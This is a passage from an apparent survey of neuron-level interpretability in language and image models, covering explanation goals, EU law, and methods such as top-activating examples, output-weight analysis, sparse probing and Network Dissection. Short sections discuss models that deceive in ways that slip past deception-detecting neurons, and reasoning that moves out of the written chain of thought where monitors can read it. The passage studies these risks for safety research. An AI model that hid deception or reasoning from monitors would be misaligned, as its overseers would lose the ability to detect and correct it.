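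Researchers may also want to learn about the world from a model. Sharkey and colleagues reason that an AI system that outperforms human-designed tools in some science must represent something people don't yet know, and they ask what models that predict protein structure could teach us about protein folding. This approach succeeds only if what the model learned is true of the world. The pneumonia model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Knowing this is useful for debugging the model, but a doctor who took it for a medical discovery would be wrong. Lipton suggests that scientists treat such patterns as hypotheses and test them by experiment.

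### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Lipton distinguishes two kinds of interpretability. Transparency concerns how a model works. Post-hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation concerns what else people can learn from the model, for example through a saliency map or a list of similar cases. A post-hoc explanation can be informative without describing the mechanism, and developers can add one to an opaque model without making the model less accurate. But they may end up optimising the explanation to sound convincing. Lipton compares this risk with university admissions, where decisions attributed to applicants' "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

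Transparency comes in three forms. The strictest, simulatability, requires that a person could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. GPT-2 XL is far too large for this. The input and output weights of its neurons alone number about 983 million, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need 31 years to do these multiplications for a single token. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure, for example by proving that it always arrives at the same solution. Such proofs exist for linear models but not for modern deep learning.

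Neuron analysis aims at the remaining form of transparency, decomposability, in which each part of the model has an intuitive explanation. Lipton warns that even this can mislead. In a linear model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has data on old age, infancy and weak immune systems. The weight is easy to read but means little without the other weights. The same is probably true of neurons, because the effect of one neuron's output depends on what the others add to the residual stream.

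A finding about a neuron counts as transparency when it describes the mechanism, such as how later layers use the neuron's output. A list of texts on which the neuron fires is an after-the-fact explanation.

### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three ways to evaluate explanations. In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding, real users perform the real task, such as diagnosing patients if the users are doctors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well people do with explanations from another person. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that don't require experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what change to the input would change the output. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants and measures a substitute for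 quality, such as how short an explanation is.

Researchers can count how many neurons they need to describe a behaviour, as Arora and colleagues did when they compared neurons with sparse autoencoders. They can ask people to read a description of a neuron and predict where it fires. Or they can give auditors access to a model's neurons and see whether this helps them find a flaw that someone planted in it.

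The first of these tests is the easiest to run, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such substitutes most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. A finding that neurons can be described briefly is therefore valuable only if short descriptions help someone do something. People's preferences among explanations are also weak evidence, because people may prefer a simple false explanation to a complicated true one. Asking them to predict the model's output is a better test because their predictions can be checked against what the model does.

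### Where the purposes conflict

An explanation simple enough for the person affected to use is usually too coarse to support a safety claim. Suppose a bank correctly tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned €3,000 more a year. She can check her income on file and decide whether to apply again. But the explanation would still be true if the bank's model applied a different rule to people from another district, so an inspector trying to rule out discrimination would learn almost nothing from it. A complete account of the model's neurons might satisfy the inspector, but the applicant couldn't use it.

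Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local explanations, which cover one decision, from global ones, which cover general patterns. They add that the time available matters. A nurse at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be able to spend days on it.

Explanations that help people challenge decisions can also help them game the system. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before. This lowers the ratio of their debt to their available credit without making them more likely to repay. If enough people do it, the score becomes a worse predictor of repayment.

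Debugging and detection can conflict as well. Suppose developers find neurons that fire when a model deceives someone, and train the model until those neurons stop firing. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now do so in a way that doesn't involve those neurons, and the developers can no longer use them to find out which. To keep the neurons as an independent test for deception, the developers can't train against them, which rules out one way of fixing the problem.

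### What European law requires

European Union law mainly concerns the people and organisations that use AI systems or are affected by their decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase.

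A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy. A court-appointed expert thought the firm should disclose much more, including the formula, the customer's value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own.

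The Court of Justice held instead that the customer has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the firm from explaining it. If the firm believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

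The ruling also suggests that telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result could be enough. The firm can produce this counterfactual explanation by rerunning its model with the data changed. SHAP scores would be a risky substitute, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores don't generally show how the output responds to a change. A list of active neurons would fail the Court's test for the same reason as the formula.

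The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Its main transparency rule, *Article 13*, currently requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, human oversight arrangements and, where applicable, any technical features that help explain the output.

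Article 13 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

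The European Commission's *Article 86* gives individuals a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an Annex III system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't extend to critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

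The date for Article 86 is less clear. The Digital Omnibus kept its original date of 2 August 2026, so the right appears to apply already. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

None of these provisions requires knowledge of individual neurons. A provider can comply by supplying accuracy figures, clear instructions and explanations that relate inputs to outputs. The case for studying neurons must therefore rest on science and safety, where researchers disagree about how much they need to understand.

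### How much understanding to aim for

The most ambitious aim is to reverse engineer the whole model. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has compared this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The best argument for this aim is that only a complete account of a model could show that something is absent from it. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Olah and his colleagues argued that listing all of a model's features would be a major step towards ruling out certain mechanisms, such as one for deliberate deception.

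Sharkey and colleagues add that models often solve problems in ways people wouldn't expect. Some image models, for example, have identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who looked only for expected concepts, such as fins, would miss the model's reliance on fingers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers might build extremely powerful AI within a few years and should not deploy it without understanding it better. He compared the goal to an MRI scan and said that Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. This goal is more modest than a complete explanation of a model, because a scan can find many problems without one, but a clean result doesn't prove that the model has no problems.

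The main objection to full reverse engineering is that most of the benefit may come only at the end. Even if researchers could explain 90% of a model's computation, the part responsible for deception might be in the other 10%. Barez and colleagues also write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in late 2025 that it was moving away from full reverse engineering. The team starts with a specific safety problem and a measurable task that stands in for it. The researchers try the simplest method first, which may be reading the model's output, and turn to more complicated ones only if that fails. This approach gives them regular evidence of whether they are making progress, which is an advantage in a field where early probes seemed to work even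 on random vectors.

With this approach, the task may be a poor substitute for the problem. A detector that catches a model lying on researchers' instructions might miss the lies of a more capable model that has its own reasons to lie. Choosing the task in advance also makes it harder to discover problems nobody has thought of, but this objection is less serious because the task itself can be to find unexpected flaws.

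Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large models are complex systems whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They think nobody should expect an explanation of such a model to be short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study patterns across many neurons at once, much as a forecaster can predict a storm without following each molecule of air.

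Defenders of mechanistic work can reply that nobody has to grasp the whole model at once. Programmers understand large programs one part at a time, and researchers can isolate at least some of a model's intermediate steps, as they did when they traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. This reply works for behaviours that depend on a small part of the network, but not for a dangerous tendency spread across most of it, and only experiments can show how common such tendencies are. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is therefore much stronger against trying to explain a whole model than against explaining particular behaviours. They also want to look inside models, so they disagree with researchers who study neurons mainly about the scale at which to do it.

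### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is far easier to read than activations, which is a practical reason not to study neurons. Developers can have people or other AI systems check it for signs of deception. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well such a check reveals what the model is doing.

If monitorability declined, the case for reading internals would be stronger, because the easiest alternative, reading the model's written reasoning, would be less reliable. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that written reasoning is most informative when a model can't do the task without it. If more capable models can do harder tasks without writing anything down, developers will be able to rely on the text for fewer tasks. Activations don't have this limitation, because the computation that leads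 to an answer has to take place in them whether or not the model writes it down.

A model that does more of its reasoning without text has more internal computation to decipher, so the change that makes internal methods more necessary may also make them harder to use. A decline in monitorability also wouldn't be a reason to study neurons rather than Hendrycks and Hiscott's larger patterns, since both approaches read activations.

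## Observing what makes a neuron fire

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large collection of text through the model, record the neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages where the activation is highest. Anything those passages have in common is a candidate for what the neuron responds to. The method needs no labelled data.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied what makes neurons fire in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer and computed each one's activation on every sentence prefix in the training data. The prefixes of "I love dogs", for example, are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most and noted every pattern that appeared in at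 least three of them.

The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons. A neuron in the first layer fired on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer fired on text about television shows. Patterns in the first nine layers were mostly about wording, while those in later layers were more often about topics. But the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which doesn't suggest that each neuron had a single meaning. Depending on the layer, 20% to 35% of the prefixes fitted no pattern.

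Top examples are also a tiny and extreme sample, in this case 25 prefixes from about 100 million tokens. A more careful procedure is to divide the neuron's activations into bands, from weakest to strongest, and read a random sample from each. The weak bands usually contain far more tokens, so researchers have to decide how much weight to give them.

The imaginary neuron fired 1,000 times on "blue" and 4,995 times on other tokens. If its activation averages 10 on "blue" and 1 elsewhere, "blue" accounts for only a sixth of the firings but two-thirds of the total activation. The share of total activation is often more informative, because the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream grows with its activation. It could still mislead if later layers are sensitive to small changes.

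### Reading a neuron's output weights

Top examples show only which inputs activate a neuron. To see what the neuron contributes to the prediction, researchers can examine its output weights, v. The model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final residual vector with a vector for that token. Taking the dot product of v with the same token vectors shows which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses.

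Suppose v = (0, 0.5, −1), as in the earlier example, and the vectors for "each" and "other" are (0.2, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 0.5). Their dot products with v are 1.5 and −1. If we ignore normalisation and the effects of later layers, an activation of 2.48 raises the score of "each" by 3.72 and lowers that of "other" by 2.48. A negative activation reverses both signs, so a gated neuron promotes opposite sets of tokens depending on the sign of its activation.

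Geva and colleagues call the input weights keys and the output weights values. They compare the MLP layer to a memory in which a pattern in the text retrieves a stored prediction. To test this, they checked whether the token each neuron promoted most came next in its top example. It almost never did in the first ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected from guessing at random from the vocabulary, but over 96% of neurons still failed the test even in those layers. In one of the better cases, a neuron in layer 15 promoted "each", which was the next word in 68% of its top 50 examples, including "But when bees and wasps resemble".

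Early layers may match poorly because they use different coordinates from the final layer, which would make the token vectors the wrong comparison. Single neurons also rarely determine a prediction. Hundreds of neurons were active in each layer at a typical token, and in at least 68% of cases the top token for the layer as a whole was not the top token for any of its neurons.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, concluded that the vectors that neurons add often promote a concept people can recognise. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that in GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens, such as years, become more common from about the middle of the model. In the last layers, neurons that suppress such sets outnumber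 them.

The suppressing neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years therefore fires mostly just before years. Anyone who read only its top examples would probably conclude that it promotes years, the opposite of its effect. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that many promoting and suppressing neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate.

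Output weights can also mislead. One neuron in the last layer had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the score of any token. When Gurnee and colleagues raised its activation, the model became less certain of its predictions, while their ranking stayed mostly the same. The neuron's output lengthened the residual vector, so the final normalisation step shrank everything else in it. They could not have found this effect from the neuron's top examples or its list of promoted tokens.

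For these reasons, it helps to check interpretations based on a neuron's weights and those based on its activations against each other. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) interprets neurons from their weights and then tests the interpretations on text. A language model writes 40 sentences that should activate a neuron if its interpretation is right, and 40 sentences unrelated to that interpretation.

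### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early example predates the widespread use of transformers. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, solely to predict the next byte, roughly one character. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it, which in this case consisted of 4,096 numbers.

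Radford and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to judge from these numbers whether a review was positive, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. When they inspected what each unit contributed, one stood out. Its values on film reviews formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

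This is much stronger evidence than a list of top examples because it covers all the reviews in the test, not just those with extreme activations. Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network was writing reviews. The reviews came out positive or negative as intended, although the negative ones sometimes contained a positive sentence.

However, the network was trained only on product reviews, where sentiment is probably one of the most useful things to track. A model trained on all kinds of text would gain less from a unit devoted to it. The results also don't show whether the unit responds to something else in text that expresses no opinion. And the unit is part of a recurrent network's running summary, so it isn't a neuron in the sense of an MLP unit.

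### Curve detectors

The most thorough observational study of individual neurons concerns an image classifier, InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues examined ten neurons in one layer, each of which seemed to detect curves at a different orientation. They focused on neuron 379, which fired in about 11% of cases.

Cammarata and colleagues first generated images from scratch, adjusting the pixels to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The results were always curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. They then sampled real images from across the range of activations. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of these by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. The strongest activations came from curves at the right orientation.

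Many of the images that activated the neuron most were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To test this, the team traced which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to the activation, and found that the clocks' curved outlines were responsible. They also drew simple curves, some of which produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for real images. Changing the colour made little difference. When they rotated a curve, the neuron's response faded and a neighbouring curve detector began to fire.

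Weak activations were harder to explain. Most of the neuron's firings were weak, and Cammarata had put many of those images in the group with no curve. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and their tracing method revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed in many pictures. Their explanation is plausible, but supporting a claim about even one neuron's whole range of activations takes a lot of work.

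Language neurons are harder to study this way. Researchers can smoothly vary a curve's orientation or radius while holding everything else constant. Most topics and grammatical roles can't be varied smoothly, and changing one word in a sentence often changes several properties at once.

### Surveys of whole models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for simple patterns across all the neurons in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron's activation is exactly zero unless it fires, and researchers don't have to choose a threshold for firing.

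In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Voita and colleagues call them dead, though some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Early layers may need fewer neurons because they deal mostly with words and short phrases, and there are far fewer of these than there are finer distinctions of meaning in later layers.

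Some of the living neurons in the first half were token detectors. Voita and colleagues count a neuron as a token detector if no more than five tokens account for at least 95% of its firings, and if it fires at least 95% of the time when those tokens appear. This is much stricter than looking for a shared pattern in the neuron's top examples, because it also counts the neuron's other firings and its failures to fire. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, or about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter.

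The output weights of the "weather" neuron promote "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow the word, and suppress "weather" itself. Over 80% of token detectors suppress their own tokens. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model is removing the current word from the residual stream as it builds a prediction of the next one.

They also found neurons that respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of what the text says. They identified these by calculating the mutual information between position and firing, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons each fire at their own set of positions, and together they cover every position. A positional neuron's top examples might have no content in common, so a reader could easily dismiss the neuron as meaningless. These neurons also don't fit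 the view that MLP layers are memories that match patterns in text.

Architecture affects the number of dead neurons. The 350-million-parameter OPT model had none, apparently because its layers normalise the residual stream at a different point from those of the other OPT models. Neurons with GELU or Swish activations rarely output exactly zero, so a survey of newer models would need another definition of firing.

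Gurnee and colleagues took a different approach. If separately trained models develop the same neuron, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. They compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron i in one model, they searched another model for the neuron j whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the second model's neurons, and averaged the result over the other four models:

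excess correlation of i = average of [max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ_mixed(i, j)]

Subtracting the second term removes any similarity that doesn't depend on individual neurons. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons "universal" and summarise their share as 1–5%.

Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally fired strongly, as expected of a unit that detects a single thing. Most had a clear interpretation. Many responded to a particular word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet each had a neuron that fired on that letter. Others fired after a comma, on plurals, or on places in Canada or Japan.

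The low share is not enough to support Gurnee and colleagues' view that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. They acknowledge that no principle determines the cut-off of 0.5. Two models could also divide the same subject among their neurons differently, so that every neuron was interpretable but few had a counterpart in the other model. The result is compatible with Cammarata's estimate that about 70% of neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main function.

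More recent work has followed universal neurons through training and into larger models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) also examined five models and found that these neurons appear early in training and become more numerous, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at later stages. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* matches neurons between models of up to about 30 billion parameters. Matching each pair of models takes about a day on eight GPUs. The paper tests the prediction that, as models grow, neurons with counterparts in other models become more selective relative to the rest. For language models, however, it measures selectivity by how much a neuron's output weights single out a few tokens, not by how few kinds of input the neuron responds to.

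Researchers also use top examples to interpret neurons they have already chosen for their effect on a task. Arora and colleagues read the examples for every neuron in a circuit that chooses between "has" and "have" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". Many of the neurons responded to number, tense or agreement, and one fired before forms of "be" in different languages and before some other verbs. Choosing neurons this way avoids spending time on ones that don't matter to the task. However, a reader who knows the task is grammatical may also find grammar in the examples more easily.

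### How the corpus shapes the meaning

The main weakness of top examples is that they depend on the text searched as well as the neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a Google model that turns sentences into vectors. They first searched questions from the website Quora. The questions that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the unit seemed to respond to song titles.

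The same unit's top examples from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Its top examples from novels included a character pulling out a document, another taking a business card from a pocket and a third taking a walkie-talkie out of his coat. Each list suggests a clear meaning, but the three meanings are unrelated.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how common this was, using four collections with over 600,000 sentences. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained a single unit's top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets but in only 14% of the random sets. The patterns in the top examples were therefore mostly real. But they differed between collections, and a typical unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

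One reason is that each collection covers only a small part of the language. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the most extreme sentences of a collection in any direction are likely to be close neighbours with something in common. A reader then notices this similarity, which may have little to do with the unit. In the Quora collection, the most unusual 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all top examples, but the illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed those sentences. Annotators also differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns.

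In this experiment, random directions produced patterns just as often as the units did, in 82% of sets, so a convincing list of top examples is weak evidence that a unit has a stable meaning. The units were coordinates of BERT's final sentence vector, which are closer to axes of the residual stream than to MLP neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that MLP neurons lack stable meanings. Researchers who interpret MLP neurons should still check whether random directions in the same layer produce equally convincing lists.

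Some of BERT's units were consistently related to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose. In any single collection, 23–30% of unit-word pairs showed this pattern, far above the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, but chance alone would almost never produce that result. Because this test uses the full range of activations, it can detect relationships that would not appear in a list of ten sentences.

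Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) instead draws its examples from the Pile, a dataset that combines many kinds of text, and studies neurons that are each associated with one particular next token. It argues that such neurons are more likely to behave consistently, but concedes that the illusion could recur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

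Observing a neuron's activations on varied text makes a proposed meaning for it more credible. Researchers still need labelled passages to calculate the neuron's precision and recall, and interventions to find out how it affects the model's output.

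## Testing neurons against labelled concepts

To test whether a neuron responds to a concept, a researcher needs text in which people or software have marked where the concept occurs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens are place names, and the neuron fires on 90 of them and on 90 other tokens. Its recall, the share of the concept's tokens on which it fires, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its firings that fall on the concept, is 50%.

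recall = 90 / 100 = 0.9

precision = 90 / (90 + 90) = 0.5

The neuron fires on nearly every place name, but half of its firings are on other text. Its top 20 examples may still all be place names if it fires most strongly on those.

Accuracy, the share of all tokens classified correctly, is a poor measure here. The neuron is right about 90 place names and 9,810 other tokens, which makes 99%, but a neuron that never fired would also score 99%. Researchers therefore often combine precision and recall in the F1 score:

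F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.64

These numbers depend on the threshold for firing. With a higher threshold, the neuron might fire on 60 place names and 10 other tokens, which raises precision to 0.86 and lowers recall to 0.6. Precision also depends on the share of place names in the test set. The neuron fires on fewer than 1% of the tokens that aren't place names, so a balanced set of 100 place names and 100 other tokens would produce about one false positive and a precision of 0.99. High precision on balanced data is therefore weak evidence of high precision on ordinary text.

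The errors can be informative too, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, or to a broader concept than the label. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower concept, such as French nouns instead of French. Researchers need the right negative examples to tell these possibilities apart. If they test a supposed politician neuron only on the names of politicians and other people, they can't rule out that it responds to politics in general. If the negative examples are random tokens, the neuron might respond to people in general.

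### How far a neuron and a concept overlap

A single overlap score, intersection over union (IoU), can also replace precision and recall. It is the number of tokens where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where either or both are true. For the place-name neuron, that is 90 / 190, or 0.47.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used this score to label the units of image classifiers automatically. They assembled a collection of images with labels for over a thousand concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set the threshold so that the unit fired at 0.5% of image positions, and compared the regions where it fired with the labelled regions:

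IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

M_k is the region of an image where unit k fires, L_c is the region labelled with concept c, the bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums run over the images. A unit counts as a detector if its score for some concept exceeds 0.04, and it is labelled with its highest-scoring concept.

That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size meet it if they share about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for estimating what share of units is interpretable.

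Human raters also checked Network Dissection's labels for units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, raters had agreed with a human-written label for 194 of 256 units. For these units, they judged 71% of Network Dissection's labels to be good descriptions, compared with 91% of the human-written ones. Network Dissection did worse in the first layer, at 37% compared with 82%, because its collection of labelled images had few suitable labels for simple colours and textures.

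*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units passed the 0.04 threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. These figures don't suggest a general match between single units and human concepts, though a network may not need many of the listed concepts.

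### Ranking neurons with a probe

An overlap score measures one neuron at a time, so it can miss a concept that several neurons represent together. A probe can use all of those neurons at once.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained probes to predict properties such as a word's part of speech. They studied recurrent translation and language models, so their units, like the sentiment neuron, belong to a running summary of the text and not to an MLP layer. For each possible label, the probe multiplies every unit's activation by a weight θ and adds up the results, then converts the totals into probabilities. Training minimises

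loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second pushes unneeded weights to zero, and the third tends to spread weight across units that carry the same information. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms. After training, the units with the largest weights, positive or negative, rank highest.

For English parts of speech in the translation model, the probe was 93.5% accurate with all units. When Dalvi and colleagues zeroed all but the top-ranked 10%, accuracy fell to 69.8%, and when they kept only the bottom 10% it fell to 15.8%. The ranking therefore reflects which units the probe relies on. But a new probe trained on just the bottom 10% reached 80.6%, not far below the 89.1% for one trained on the top 10%, so many low-ranked units also carried information about parts of speech.

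It isn't clear how much of this information was grammatical. Giving each word its most frequent tag was 91.6% accurate, so a probe could do well mainly by recognising words.

Nouns and verbs involved several dozen units, while the months of the year involved only a couple. The ten words that most activated one of the month units were nine months and "presidential". Another unit had strongly positive activations on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative ones on past forms such as "misappropriated". A test that counted only positive activations would have missed this unit's response to past forms.

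### Probes limited to a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues limited each probe to at most k neurons. Setting k to 1 shows how well the best single neuron predicts the concept, and raising k shows how many neurons it takes to predict it well. Testing every possible set quickly becomes impractical as k grows, since a GPT-2 XL layer has 6,400 neurons but about 20 million pairs. The researchers therefore first discarded neurons whose average activation differed little between examples with and without the concept. For small k, they then used an exact algorithm to find the best set among the remaining neurons. For larger k, they retrained the probe repeatedly, keeping fewer of the highest-weighted neurons each time.

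"Finding Neurons in a Haystack: Case Studies with Sparse Probing" looked for over 100 concepts in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts included natural and programming languages, parts of speech, and facts about people, such as their occupation. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to broad contexts such as Python code. In the early layers, many neurons each fired on many unrelated phrases, and identifying a phrase such as "social security" required a combination of these neurons.

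Concepts needed fewer neurons on average as the models grew. Some gained a dedicated neuron and some split into finer concepts, but many didn't change. Gurnee and colleagues don't call even their best examples monosemantic, because they had no conclusive way to show that a neuron responds to only one concept.

### Neurons for particular languages

Labelling is easier when a concept applies to a whole text, as a language does. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through models such as LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. They then calculated a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE) for each neuron:

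p_k = share of tokens in language k on which the neuron's activation is positive

q_k = p_k / (sum of p over all languages)

LAPE = −Σ q_k log q_k

The score is low if most of the total comes from one or two languages. Suppose a neuron fires on 30% of French tokens, 1% of English tokens and 1% of German tokens. The values of q are about 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, and the entropy is 0.28. If it fired equally often in all three languages, the entropy would be 1.10, the maximum.

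Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. Neurons that rarely fire can also score low. One that fired on 0.3% of French tokens and 0.01% of tokens in each of the other languages would score the same 0.28, so the team also required a minimum firing rate, set at the 95th percentile of all the rates. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on these thresholds. Because the method selects a fixed 1%, the number of neurons selected is a poor measure of how specialised the model is.

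*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons shared by several languages can still count as language-specific. With 20 languages, a neuron that fired equally on two of them would have a low LAPE score, 0.69 out of a possible 3.00. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) also requires each neuron to have a dominant language, and uses the more cautious term "language-associated". The caution is sensible because a neuron that seems specific to Russian might just detect Cyrillic letters. LAPE also ignores negative activations, which matter for gated neurons. A low score doesn't show that the model depends on the neuron to use the language. Researchers have to test that by ablation.

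### Rotating the axes

A neuron that matches a concept isn't special if any other direction in the layer would match one equally well. Earlier work on image models had found random combinations of units as interpretable as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units. The next layer could reverse the rotation exactly, so the network would classify images just as well. They then counted the concepts that at least one axis matched.

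Rotation reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, found a significant drop in both networks it tested. This is strong evidence that the units of these networks are more meaningful than random directions.

Finding units that match labelled concepts doesn't show that networks need them. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, even though the network had far fewer of these units.

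Bolukbasi and colleagues found the opposite in BERT, where random directions produced patterns as often as single units did. The difference may come from the tests, since people can find a pattern in almost any ten similar sentences, while Network Dissection requires overlap with fixed labels. It may also come from the units, since BERT's were coordinates of a sentence vector, whereas AlexNet's form a privileged basis.

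De Varda and colleagues found only a small advantage for the original axes over random rotations in the residual streams of 12 language models. For labelled linguistic properties, the average gain in correlation ranged from 0.018 for the grammaticality of sentences to 0.054 for how strongly a word's meaning relates to each of the senses. The original axes had an advantage in 9 to 12 of the models, depending on the group of properties.

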